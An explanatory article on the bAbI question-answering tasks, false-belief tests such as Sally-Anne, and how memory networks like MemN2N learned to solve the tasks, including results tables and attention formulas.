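# The bAbI tasks as a test of story reasoning in neural networks, and their limits for testing mental-state inference

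## Story questions, neural networks and false-belief tests before 2015

The bAbI tasks are twenty sets of short, computer-generated stories with questions. Facebook AI Research published them in 2015 to test whether a neural network, a program that learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules, can learn to reason about a text. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presented the tasks as prerequisites for any system meant to converse with people. Networks that could store sentences in memory soon passed nearly all of them. Researchers then adapted the format to ask about characters' beliefs, and the networks did much worse on those questions.

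In a typical story from the easiest task, Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway, and then Mary travels to the office. The question is "Where is Mary?" and the answer is "the office."

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) wrote stories in the style of the bAbI tasks, but with questions that depend on what a character believes. For example, Anne and Sally are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. The question is where Sally will look for the milk, and the correct answer is the fridge, because she did not see Anne move it.

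The two stories look alike, since each has a few plain sentences followed by a question with a one-word answer. To answer the question about Mary, a reader only needs to keep track of where everyone and everything is, which is called the world state, and update it with each sentence. The question about Sally also requires a second record, of where she believes the milk is, which must stop changing when she leaves. Psychologists call Sally's mistaken idea a false belief, and the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind. Since 2015, researchers have been studying how much the two kinds of question differ for neural networks. Some networks have seemed able to answer the second kind but were using shortcuts that didn't require tracking beliefs.

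### How a network learns to answer a question

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one on story questions, a researcher feeds in a story and a question, and the formula gives a probability for each word that might be the answer. A training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable, and repeats this over thousands of examples. Nobody programs in the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time, but training may build something equivalent into the weights if it helps to predict the answers.

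A network with enough weights can memorise its examples, so researchers measure its accuracy on a test set, a second collection of stories that they keep out of training. The training and test stories usually come from the same source, however, so a test set does not guard against accidental patterns that appear in both. If the milk ended up in the pantry in every story, a network that always answered "pantry" when asked where the milk was would score 100 per cent on unseen stories without following any of them. Such a pattern, which gives the right answer without the ability that the test is meant to measure, is called a shortcut.

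The formula works on numbers, so each word must first be converted into numbers. The usual method assigns every word a vector, which is a list of perhaps fifty numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. Words that are used in the same way in the examples tend to end up with similar vectors. For example, "went", "moved" and "travelled" all mean that a person has changed place, so the network can treat them alike without losing accuracy. The simplest way to get a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. The sum is the same whatever the word order, so "Mary followed John" and "John followed Mary" get the same vector, and a network that uses sums needs some other way of marking order.

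Attention is a weighted lookup over stored sentences. In the memory-based model that Nematzadeh and colleagues describe, the network stores each sentence of the story as a vector and weights it by its similarity to the question. The weights are positive and add up to one. For the story about Mary, a well-trained network might give 0.04 to the bathroom sentence, 0.01 to the one about John and 0.95 to the office sentence (these figures are only illustrative). It then blends the vectors in those proportions, so the blend comes almost entirely from the office sentence, and computes the answer from it. Because the weights vary smoothly, training can improve the lookup gradually, which would be impossible if the network had to pick just one sentence.

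Similarity alone is not enough, though, because two of the three sentences mention Mary and the network has to learn to use the later one. The Sally question is harder. In the latest sentence about the milk, Anne moves it, but the network must not base its answer on that sentence, because Sally has already left the kitchen. The sentence in which she leaves does not mention the milk.

### Why researchers worked with artificial data

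Researchers have long used small, invented problems to study neural networks. The first precedent that Weston and colleagues list is the XOR problem, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert discussed in 1969. A network must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The simplest kind of network multiplies the inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold $t$. No choice of weights lets it compute XOR. When both inputs are 0 the output must be 0, so $t$ cannot be negative. When only one input is 1 the output must be 1, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \geq t$, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A network with another layer of units between input and output can solve the problem. The four XOR examples show this limit of single-layer networks more clearly than any amount of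 ordinary data would have.

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s, let a person type instructions and questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table. The program moved the blocks and replied. It followed hand-written rules and did not learn from examples. Later researchers could still benefit from using a closed world like SHRDLU's, where the computer stores the position of every block and an answer can therefore be checked with certainty.

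Weston and colleagues had a further reason for using artificial data. They observed that simple methods tend to beat elaborate ones on very large collections of real text. Their example was the N-gram model, which predicts the next word from the few words before it. Such models were still competitive in 2015, though they were not thought to understand text. Researchers who follow the scores on real data may therefore never try a more complicated design that could reason. Artificial data could make such designs worth trying, and two groups had already used it in 2014 to develop networks with a separate memory.

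Results on existing reading tests were also hard to interpret. MCTest, which Richardson and colleagues released in 2013, consists of 660 stories with questions. Suppose a question asked why a girl was late for a party. A system might answer wrongly because it failed to connect "she" with the girl, or because it did not know that people who miss a bus arrive late. The score is the same in both cases, so the researcher does not learn what to repair. Weston and colleagues made this complaint about both MCTest and Aristo, an Allen Institute for AI project built around school science exams. They added that the best systems on such tests relied on hand-crafted patterns or on statistics from huge bodies of text, which made even success hard to interpret. They also judged that the MCTest training set was probably too small to contain all the reasoning its test set required.

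Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. Each item is a short statement followed by a question with two possible answers. In one, Joan makes sure to thank Susan for the help she had received, and the question is who received it. The answer is Joan, but if "received" is changed to "given", the answer becomes Susan. Weston and colleagues thought results on this test were easy to interpret, but they objected that it came with no training examples and that its items require knowledge missing from the text, such as who usually thanks whom. A network that starts with random weights cannot get that knowledge from the test, so a failure could mean that it cannot reason or only that it lacked the relevant facts.

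A simulated world deals with both problems because its designer decides which skill each question needs, puts all the necessary knowledge into the training stories, and can generate as many stories as the model needs. But the designer's habits also shape the data, creating shortcuts that let a model answer questions without the intended skill.

### The Sally-Anne test

Developmental psychologists had been dealing with a version of the same problem, right answers for wrong reasons, since the 1980s. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, predicted that autistic children would have specific difficulty attributing beliefs to other people. They tested this with a puppet play like one that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had devised, and compared autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome.

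The play has two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble (the belief question), then where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was in the beginning (the memory question).

To reach the right answer by reasoning, a child has to notice that Sally saw the marble go into the basket and did not see it leave. The child must also assume that a belief stays the same until something changes it. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, point out that three separate attempts to write the Sally-Anne reasoning in formal logic all needed this assumption, a "principle of inertia". The story about Mary requires a similar assumption, that she stays in the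 office until a sentence describes her moving. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally's belief has to stay the same even though the marble moves.

The test includes two control questions because "basket" is an easy answer to give. A child who guesses between the two containers is right half the time on one question, but gets all three right only one time in eight. The controls also distinguish different kinds of mistake, as the answers below show.

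| How the child arrives at the answers | Belief question | Reality question | Memory question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows what Sally saw | basket | box | basket |
| Missed the moment when Anne moved the marble | basket | basket | basket |
| Always names the marble's present place | box | box | box |
| Names the first place unless the question asks about the present | basket | box | basket |

A child who missed the marble being moved answers the belief question correctly, but only because the child holds the same false belief as Sally. The reality question identifies these children. The memory question identifies children who have forgotten where the marble started. Their wrong answers about Sally may be failures of memory rather than evidence about theory of mind.

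The rule in the last row answers all three questions correctly without taking Sally into account, because the belief question and the memory question have the same answer whenever Sally's belief is false. To detect the rule, an experimenter needs a second story in which Sally stays and watches the marble move, so that the right answer to the belief question becomes "box". Such an odd rule is not much of a concern when testing a child who hears one story and gets no corrections, but a network trained on thousands of stories with the answers supplied can learn any rule that fits them.

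Most typically developing children over four give the right answer, while younger ones usually name the box. Blackburn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 178 studies, with more than 4,000 children, that found this pattern across countries and many variations of the task. Nematzadeh and colleagues put the change a year earlier, at three, which disagrees with the rest of this literature. Autistic children usually pass much later, which Blackburn and colleagues say was first observed in the 1985 experiment. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, note that most three-year-olds consistently name the object's real location, so their errors are not guesses. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some think these children do not yet distinguish a belief from a fact, while others think they do, but cannot hold back their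 own knowledge long enough to answer.

The passing age of four also depends on an adult asking the child a direct question. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) reviewed experiments that instead rely on children's spontaneous responses. The results suggest that infants can attribute false beliefs in their second year. If so, much of what the Sally-Anne test measures between the ages of two and four is the ability to handle the question. The story datasets for neural networks also use direct questions.

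### The ice-cream van test

In 1985 Perner and Wimmer published a test of second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other people's beliefs, using a longer story. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and the ice-cream man tells them he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John he is moving to the church. On the way he happens to meet Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know they met. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go for her ice cream.

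The answer is the park. The van is at the church and Mary knows it, so a child who considers only where the van is, or only what Mary knows, will say the church. This test also has control questions, such as whether Mary knows where the van is. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016) asked the belief question only of children who had correctly answered a memory question and a reality question, so a child who got the belief question wrong had at least shown some grasp of the plot.

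Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could answer the second-order question, according to Nematzadeh and colleagues. Later estimates are both lower and higher. The review *Children's understanding of second-order mental states* (2009) puts the first successes at about five or six and notes that the age depends on the method. In *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) give seven for the ice-cream story and five for a later, simplified test. The simplified test has a shorter story with fewer characters and scenes, and children get feedback on the questions as they go. Fadda and colleagues tested 30 typically developing boys with an average age of ten and a half, and only half of them passed.

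Rewriting the story made a large difference of two years, which has sustained a dispute over whether children who fail lack the idea that one belief can contain another, or have the idea but lose track of a long plot. The same uncertainty applies to a neural network that fails on a long story about beliefs.

A child who wrongly answers "the church" to the standard question may have considered only where the van is, or may have worked out what Mary knows and stopped there. Arslan and colleagues used a story that distinguishes these two errors. A boy, Murat, puts chocolate in a drawer, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box without noticing that he sees her. After both have left, their mother moves it to the TV stand. Children are then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is "drawer", while "toy box" is where Murat believes the chocolate is and "TV stand" is where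 it actually is. Of the answers from 72 children aged five and six, 17 per cent were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65 per cent named the place where Murat believed the chocolate to be and 29 per cent named its real place, so most of the children who failed had worked out one person's belief but not the other's.

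## The twenty bAbI tasks, published in 2015

Every bAbI story comes from a simulation that works like an old text adventure game, in which a player types commands such as "get lamp" and a program tracks the consequences. In Weston and colleagues' simulation, the program chose the commands instead of a player, wrote them out as English sentences and calculated the answers to questions about the story, so nobody had to write stories or mark answers by hand.

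### From commands to a story

The simulated world consists of places, objects and people, and the program stores a state for each. A person's state includes where they are, what they are carrying and sometimes a condition such as hunger. An object's state can include its size, its colour and whether it is edible, and boxes and tables can hold other objects. For each place, the program stores which places are next to it and in which direction.

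*Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) reproduces the file that sets up this world for eleven of the tasks. The file lists six places (bedroom, kitchen, garden, hallway, bathroom and office), three objects that people can pick up (apple, football and milk), a table, and four people (John, Mary, Sandra and Daniel). It also gives each person and object a starting place. For example, John, the apple and the milk all start in the kitchen.

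Characters in the simulated world can go somewhere, get an object, take it out of another object, put it in or on something, give it to someone or drop it. They can also look around, examine a thing or check what they are carrying. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2015) lists two more commands that only "gods" can use, one to create objects and one to change a fact about the world directly. A story needs something like the second command to make John hungry, because none of his own actions would do it.

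Before carrying out a command, the program checks it against the current world state. A character cannot pick up an object that someone already has, drop something they are not holding, or walk to a place that is not connected to where they are. These constraints keep the stories coherent and make them easier to reason about, because a reader who learns that Joe picked up the football can conclude that the football was where Joe was.

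A researcher can give a character a rule for choosing commands, such as looking for food when hungry. A character without a rule chooses at random from the commands currently allowed. Each task also restricts the list of actions. Task 1 needs only "go", while task 2 uses "go", "get" and "drop".

Weston and colleagues give a three-command story as an example of task 2. Here it is with the world state after each command and a sentence that could come out:

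| Command | World state afterwards | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| joe go playground | Joe is in the playground, where the football already is | Joe went to the playground. |
| bob go office | Bob is in the office | Bob travelled to the office. |
| joe get football | Joe is in the playground, holding the football | Joe picked up the football. |

The program can now generate the question "where football?", which becomes "Where is the football?" in the text. It finds the answer, "playground", by looking up who has the football and where that person is. It does not need to interpret any English to do this.

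No sentence in the story gives the football's location, so the reader has to combine the sentence about Joe picking it up with the one about Joe going to the playground. These two are the supporting facts, the sentences needed to answer the question. The sentence about Bob is a distraction.

The simulation contains information that a reader may lack. If the milk starts in the kitchen, the program has its location before any character touches it, but a reader would have to guess. The public version of the generator, a later rewrite of the original code, keeps a second record of what a reader could have worked out so far. This record does not cover what any of the characters could have worked out. It also includes the sentence each piece of information came from, so the program can list the supporting facts for every question.

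A simple grammar turns the commands into sentences. It writes "get" as "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and "drop" as "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". It can also replace a name with a pronoun. In one story that Weston and colleagues show both as commands and as sentences, Antoine picks up the milk in the kitchen, carries it to the office, drops it and goes to the bathroom. The command "antoine drop milk" becomes a sentence saying that he left the milk "there", so the reader has to infer the place from the previous sentence.

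### The list of tasks

Weston and colleagues wanted the tasks to work like the small checks programmers often use to test software, where each check covers one function and a failure shows which part needs repair. Each task should test one skill in the simplest form possible and depend as little as possible on the other tasks. An adult with no training in logic or linguistics should be able to answer every question correctly.

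The table gives a simplified example of each task.

| Task | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One supporting fact | Mary went to the garden. Where is Mary? *garden* |
| 2 | Two supporting facts | John took the apple. John went to the bathroom. Where is the apple? *bathroom* |
| 3 | Three supporting facts | Mary went to the kitchen. Mary got the milk. Mary went to the office. Where was the milk before the office? *kitchen* |
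| 4 | Relations between two things | The bedroom is north of the bathroom. What is the bedroom north of? *bathroom* |
| 5 | Relations between three things | Mary gave the cake to Fred. Who received the cake? *Fred* |
| 6 | Yes/no questions | John is in the garden. Is John in the office? *no* |
| 7 | Counting | Sandra got the milk. Sandra took the apple. How many objects is Sandra carrying? *two* |
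| 8 | Lists | Mary took the apple. Mary picked up the milk. What is Mary holding? *apple, milk* |
| 9 | Negation | Fred is no longer in the office. Is Fred in the office? *no* |
| 10 | Indefinite knowledge | Bill is either in the park or the school. Is Bill in the park? *maybe* |
| 11 | Simple pronouns | John went to the office. Then he went to the garden. Where is John? *garden* |
| 12 | Conjunction | Mary and John went to the kitchen. Where is John? *kitchen* |
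| 13 | Plural pronouns | Mary and John went to the office. Then they went to the garden. Where is Mary? *garden* |
| 14 | Time expressions | Julie went to the park this morning. Yesterday Julie was at home. Where was Julie before the park? *home* |
| 15 | Deduction | Mice are afraid of cats. Winona is a mouse. What is Winona afraid of? *cats* |
| 16 | Induction | Lily is a frog. Lily is green. Brian is a frog. What colour is Brian? *green* |
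| 17 | Positions | The triangle is right of the square. The circle is left of the square. Is the circle left of the triangle? *yes* |
| 18 | Sizes | The box fits in the suitcase. The suitcase fits in the cupboard. Does the box fit in the cupboard? *yes* |
| 19 | Path finding | The office is north of the hallway. The garden is east of the hallway. How do you go from the garden to the office? *west, north* |
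| 20 | Motivation | John is hungry. Where will John go? *kitchen* |

Fourteen of the twenty tasks (1 to 3, 5 to 14 and 20) involve people moving around or handling objects. A model that keeps an accurate record of the world state has most of what it needs to solve them, except for task 20, which also asks about motives. Some tasks also depend on others. Weston and colleagues call task 6 a prerequisite for tasks 9 and 17, because a model that cannot answer yes/no questions will fail those two whatever it has learned about negation or positions. Tasks 3 and 6 are both prerequisites for task 18.

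### Six of the tasks in detail

In Task 1, *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016) counts four people, five ways of saying that someone moved, and six places, which makes 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible sentences. The vocabulary, including the questions, is only 19 words. A question follows every two sentences, and each story has five questions.

One training story, shown in the dataset's description on Hugging Face, includes the question "Where is Daniel?" three times. The answer is "hallway" the first two times. By the third, Daniel has travelled to the office, so the answer is "office". A model has to find the latest sentence about Daniel and take the place from it. The story's last question is about Sandra, whose latest move is seven lines earlier.

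The training set for task 1 has 200 such stories of ten sentences each, or 2,000 sentences in all. Only 120 different sentences are possible, so each one occurs about 17 times on average. Almost all the sentences in the test stories therefore also appear in the training set, and only their combinations are new.

In task 2, no sentence mentions both the object and its location. A model must work out who picked up the object, where that person went, and whether they put it down along the way. If John carries an apple to the bathroom, drops it and walks to the garden, the apple stays in the bathroom. The sentence "John went to the garden" can be a supporting fact in one story and irrelevant in another, depending on whether John still has the apple.

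Task 3 asks where an object was before its latest place, so the current world state is not enough to answer it. If Daniel goes to the kitchen, gets the apple and goes to the office, the question may be where the apple was before the office. A model needs all three sentences to reconstruct this part of the apple's route. The memory question in the Sally-Anne test also asks about an object's earlier place, but always the first one. Distance and distraction make any of these questions harder. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) reports that a bAbI problem can contain as many as 320 sentences, of which only a few matter.

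Task 16 tests induction using facts about animals rather than people's movements. In an example printed in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay*, nine sentences give the species or colour of five animals, and the question is what colour Lily is. Lily and Brian are both rhinos, and Brian is white, so the expected answer is "white". A model has to find Lily's species, then another animal of that species, then that animal's colour. One white rhino does not prove that all rhinos are white. Weston and colleagues acknowledge that induction can give a false answer, but they can control this in a simulated world. Task 15 instead tests deduction from a general rule stated in the story, such as that mice are afraid of cats.

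Path finding, task 19, requires some search. In the table's example, no sentence connects the garden with the office, so a model has to find a place that connects to both, which is the hallway. The garden is east of the hallway, so the route goes west to the hallway and then north to the office. Other sentences may describe connections that lead elsewhere, and a model may have to try one and abandon it. If every route has two steps and never doubles back, as in the published examples, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible answers, and a random guess is right about 8 per cent of the time.

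Task 20 comes closest to asking about a character's mind, but it does not test belief, because the text states each character's condition and no character is mistaken about anything. Hungry characters go to the kitchen and may pick up an apple, thirsty ones go to the kitchen and may pick up milk, tired ones go to the bedroom and may pick up pyjamas, and bored ones go to the garden and may pick up a football. The questions ask where a person will go, why they went there, or why they picked something up.

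These pairings never vary, so a model can learn them as a list. It can answer "tired" whenever someone gets the pyjamas, without looking up how that person felt. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* reports this problem with a language model, which memorised the pairings of motives and rooms but could not apply them to new ones. The paper describes the pairings as one-to-one, which is slightly too strong, because hunger and thirst both lead to the kitchen. To explain why Jason went there, a model still has to check which he felt.

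### Data, versions and supervision

Each task has 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. For most tasks these come from 200 stories with five questions each, but tasks 4, 16 and 19 have a separate story for every question. A task typically involves four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues reported a vocabulary of about 150 words across all twenty tasks, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted 177 in the version they used. Answers are a single word or a list of words, so a program can mark them right or wrong.

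The tasks also exist in Hindi and in a shuffled version, which consistently replaces each letter with another, so that "John" becomes "Sbdm". People can no longer read the shuffled stories, and ready-made tools for analysing English do not work on them, so every learner has to learn the language from the stories alone. This does not put a network that starts with random word vectors at a disadvantage, because it has no prior information about English words either. The English, Hindi and shuffled versions also come in a larger size, with 10,000 training questions per task.

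In the data files, every line of a story has a number. The answer and the line numbers of the supporting facts follow each question. When the question about Daniel first appears in his story, the file gives the answer "hallway" and the number 4, for the fourth line.

Researchers can use those line numbers in training or ignore them. With strong supervision, a model is trained on the supporting facts as well as the answers, so it can be corrected for using the wrong sentence even when its answer is right. With weak supervision, it is given only the questions and answers and has to learn which sentences matter. The line numbers are not provided at test time in either case.

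Strong supervision makes learning much easier, but texts outside a simulation rarely come with the relevant sentences marked. Weston and colleagues saw weak supervision as the eventual goal and treated strongly supervised results as an upper limit on what a weakly supervised model could be expected to reach. They recommended comparing strongly and weakly supervised models separately.

### The first results

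Weston and colleagues set the pass mark at 95 per cent. They could set it high because the data contain no errors that would make a perfect score impossible, but they admitted that both this figure and the choice of 1,000 training questions were arbitrary. They then trained several kinds of model, separately for each task.

The simplest model took all sentences that shared a word with the question and predicted the answer from their N-grams, or short word sequences. It averaged 34 per cent over the twenty tasks. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it, averaged 49 per cent. Neither model passed any task, although the LSTM came within a point of passing task 13.

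The original Memory Network, which stores the sentences and selects up to two of them to answer each question, averaged 75 per cent and passed seven tasks. An extended version, which could select more sentences, take account of word order and give answers of several words, averaged 93 per cent and passed sixteen.

They also built a more traditional system, a structured support vector machine (SVM). It used existing language software to replace pronouns with names and to work out who did what in each sentence, then learned to choose supporting facts and an answer. It averaged 79 per cent and failed nine tasks.

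| Task | N-grams | LSTM | Original Memory Network | Extended Memory Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 36 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 4: relations between two things | 50 | 61 | 71 | 100 |
| 6: yes/no questions | 49 | 48 | 47 | 100 |
| 7: counting | 52 | 49 | 68 | 85 |
| 8: lists | 40 | 45 | 77 | 91 |
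| 16: induction | 43 | 23 | 27 | 100 |
| 17: positions | 46 | 51 | 54 | 65 |
| 19: path finding | 0 | 8 | 0 | 36 |
| 20: motivation | 76 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of all twenty | 34 | 49 | 75 | 93 |

The averages do not rank the designs fairly. Memory Networks and the SVM had strong supervision, while the LSTM learned from answers alone. The SVM also relied on software that other researchers had trained on large amounts of hand-labelled text. The gap between the LSTM's 49 per cent and Memory Networks' 93 per cent therefore reflects the difference in supervision as well as the memory.

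Individual scores also need to be compared with guessing. The N-gram model, the LSTM and the original Memory Network all scored around 50 per cent on task 6, which has yes/no questions, so they had learned practically nothing about it. The LSTM's 8 per cent on path finding is also about what guessing would give. On task 20, even the N-gram model got 76 per cent, its best result on any task, as expected if fixed pairings of words reveal many of the answers.

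The results support the idea that separate tasks help diagnose a model's weaknesses. Weston and colleagues expected the original Memory Network to fail task 3, because it could use only two supporting facts, and task 4, because it ignored word order. It failed both, then passed them once the researchers removed those limits. They had not expected it to fail at yes/no questions, but afterwards found that its scoring method could not compare the question, the supporting fact and the answer all at once, which a yes/no question requires.

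When they fixed this, scores rose from 52 to 100 per cent on yes/no questions and from 71 to 100 on negation, which depends on them. Positional reasoning, which also uses yes/no questions, rose only from 46 to 57, so answering yes or no was not the only difficulty in that task.

The extended network still fell below the pass mark on four tasks: counting, lists, positions and path finding. It needed 5,000 training questions to pass lists and 10,000 to pass counting, and it failed positions and path finding even with 10,000. Weston and colleagues suspected that these last two tasks require a general search ability, which the network lacked. The SVM's results give this some support. It considered combinations of facts instead of choosing them one by one, which seemed to help with path finding, although it did badly on task 3.

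Weston and colleagues also tried joint training, in which one extended network learns all twenty tasks together. Its average score was 92 per cent, almost the same as with a separate network for each task. They found this encouraging because it meant that one model could learn many skills at once. But the number of tasks below 95 per cent rose from four to seven, and the score on task 4 fell from 100 to 80. The average hardly changed because scores on most tasks moved only slightly and a gain on positions offset part of the losses.

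### The prerequisite argument

Weston and colleagues claimed that any system able to understand text fully would have to pass all twenty tasks. Failure therefore reveals a missing skill, such as working out where the football is, which every competent reader can do. But a system that passes may still lack many other skills. The researchers wrote that a learner that solves the tasks is "not necessarily close to solving AI".

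The first half of this seems right about a finished system, but it is harder to apply to a particular training run. The extended network failed at counting with 1,000 examples and passed with 10,000, using the same design. A score below 95 per cent can therefore mean that a model learns slowly, and only a further experiment can show whether it could learn the skill at all. Weston and colleagues thought people could pick up a new task from a couple of dozen examples, and they wanted models that needed less data and less supervision than theirs.

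Success on the tasks also calls for caution, because the sentences are short, with almost no nested clauses, and the training and test stories come from the same small generator. Weston and colleagues said that the tasks should complement real data, not replace it. In his lecture slides *Memory Networks for Language Understanding*, Weston likewise required any interesting model to do well on real data after the toy tasks.

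Weston and colleagues described a feedback loop in which researchers would design harder tasks once models could pass the existing twenty, perhaps targeting the latest models' weaknesses, and then develop models to solve them. Their own work on the Memory Network was the first round, reducing the number of failed tasks from thirteen to four. They planned to add more advanced forms of deduction and induction next.

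## The memory networks that solved the tasks, 2015 to 2017

The extended Memory Network passed sixteen of the twenty tasks in 2015, but it needed training data that marked the supporting facts for every question. Researchers at Facebook and Google's DeepMind then looked for networks that could learn from questions and answers alone. By the end of 2016 one design had passed all twenty tasks, though it needed ten times as much training data and a separate network for each task.

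### Why the first Memory Network needed marked facts

Weston and colleagues first described the Memory Network in October 2014, a few months before the bAbI tasks came out. It stores each sentence of a story in its own slot and answers a question with one or two lookups. In their example, Joe picks up milk in the kitchen, takes it to the office, leaves it there and goes to the bathroom, and the network is asked "Where is the milk now?"

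The network scores every stored sentence for how well it matches the question and keeps the best one, "Joe left the milk". It then scores the sentences again, this time against the question and the chosen sentence together, and keeps "Joe travelled to the office". Finally it scores every word it knows against all three texts, and "office" comes out on top. In slightly simplified form, the score for two texts $x$ and $y$ is

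$$s(x, y) = U\Phi(x) \cdot U\Phi(y)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ lists the words in $x$, and the learned matrix $U$ turns that list into a vector. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The sentence about the bathroom also mentions Joe and comes later, so matching words is not enough to rule it out. Weston and colleagues therefore added inputs that indicate which of two sentences is older.

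Each lookup keeps one sentence and discards the rest. A slight change in the network usually leaves the same sentence on top, so training on the answers alone cannot show which sentence would have been better. Weston and colleagues got round this by training the lookups directly. The training data named the right sentences, and for each wrong sentence the procedure penalised the network by

$$\max(0,\ \gamma - s(q, \text{right}) + s(q, \text{wrong}))$$

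The penalty falls to zero once the right sentence outscores the wrong one by the margin $\gamma$.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried the same kind of network without the marked facts. Instead, they used a rule of thumb that the first sentence had to share a word with the question, and the second had to share a word with the first sentence and another with the answer. With 1,000 training questions per task, this network failed 18 of the 20 tasks, while the version with marked facts failed four.

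### The End-to-End Memory Network

The End-to-End Memory Network (MemN2N), designed by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, replaces the all-or-nothing choice with attention. Because attention weights vary smoothly, training can use errors in the answer to correct the lookups too, so nobody has to mark the supporting facts.

MemN2N turns each sentence $i$ into two vectors. The memory vector $m_i$ determines how well the sentence matches the question, and the output vector $c_i$ holds what the sentence contributes to the answer. The question becomes a vector $u$. The weight of sentence $i$ is

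$$p_i = \frac{e^{u \cdot m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot m_j}}$$

The network then blends the output vectors in those proportions and adds the blend to the question vector:

$$o = \sum_i p_i c_i, \qquad u_{\text{new}} = u + o$$

One round of this is called a hop. The next hop repeats the lookup with the new vector, so the result of each hop affects the next lookup. After the last hop, the network multiplies the final vector by another learned matrix to get a score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula.

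In this two-hop example with invented numbers, John picks up the football, Mary goes to the kitchen and John goes to the garden. Each vector has three numbers, which stand for the football, John and a place. A positive third number means the garden and a negative one means the kitchen. The question "Where is the football?" starts as $u = (4, 0, 0)$, and both hops use the same sentence vectors. Real networks use longer vectors, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean.

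| Sentence | Memory vector | Output vector | Weight in hop 1 | Weight in hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John picked up the football. | (1, 1, 0) | (−4, 4, 0) | 0.965 | 0.024 |
| Mary went to the kitchen. | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −4) | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| John went to the garden. | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 0.018 | 0.976 |

In the first hop, the inner products of the question with the three memory vectors are 4, 0 and 0. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, the first sentence gets a weight of 54.6 / 56.6, or 0.965. The blend is (−3.86, 3.86, 0), because the kitchen and the garden cancel out. Adding it to the question gives (0.14, 3.86, 0), which has a large component for John and almost none for the football.

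In the second hop, the inner products are 4, 0 and 7.72, so nearly all the weight goes to the sentence about the garden. It scores higher than the other sentence about John because its memory vector has a 2 where the other has a 1, and in this example the larger number marks the more recent sentence. The third number of the vector rises to 3.90. If "garden" scores 3.90 and "kitchen" −3.90, the network gives "garden" a probability above 99.9 per cent. After one hop the third number was still 0, so the two answers would have tied.

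The trained networks showed a similar pattern. In one story from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, John takes some milk and later moves to the hallway. The sentence where he takes the milk got weights of 0.88 and 1.00 in the first two hops, and the sentence where he moves got 1.00 in the third. They also compared networks with different numbers of hops, each trained jointly on all the tasks, with 10,000 questions per task. On task 2, which requires two supporting facts, the network with one hop got 62 per cent of the questions wrong and the network with two hops got 1.3 per cent wrong. On task 3, the error rate fell from 80 to 16 per cent with a second hop, and to 14 per cent with a third.

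Sukhbaatar and colleagues also scaled each word's vector according to its position in the sentence. With 1,000 training questions, this cut the error rate from 32 to 4 per cent on task 4, where the meaning of a sentence containing "north of" depends on word order. A learned vector for each sentence's distance from the question gave the network the order of events. During training, they inserted random empty memories so that the network would not depend too closely on exact distances.

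A fourth addition was to begin training without the exponential formula (softmax) in the lookups, which made them simpler to train, and to restore the formula when progress stopped. On task 16, the induction task about animals and their colours, this reduced the error rate from 52 to under 2 per cent.

Most of the advantage of marking the facts disappeared with 10,000 training questions per task. The best version of MemN2N got 4.2 per cent of answers wrong on average and failed three tasks. The extended Memory Network, which was trained with marked facts, got 3.2 per cent wrong and failed two.

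### The Differentiable Neural Computer

MemN2N stores every sentence unchanged and does all its reasoning after it receives the question. The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) instead revises its memory as it reads. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) developed it at DeepMind from an earlier design, the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), and described it in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*.

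The DNC has a memory in the form of a table and a controller, a neural network that learns what to write there and what to read. To write, the controller produces a weight $w_i$ for each row, an erase vector $e$ and a new vector $v$. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ then changes as follows:

$$M_{ij} \leftarrow M_{ij}(1 - w_i e_j) + w_i v_j$$

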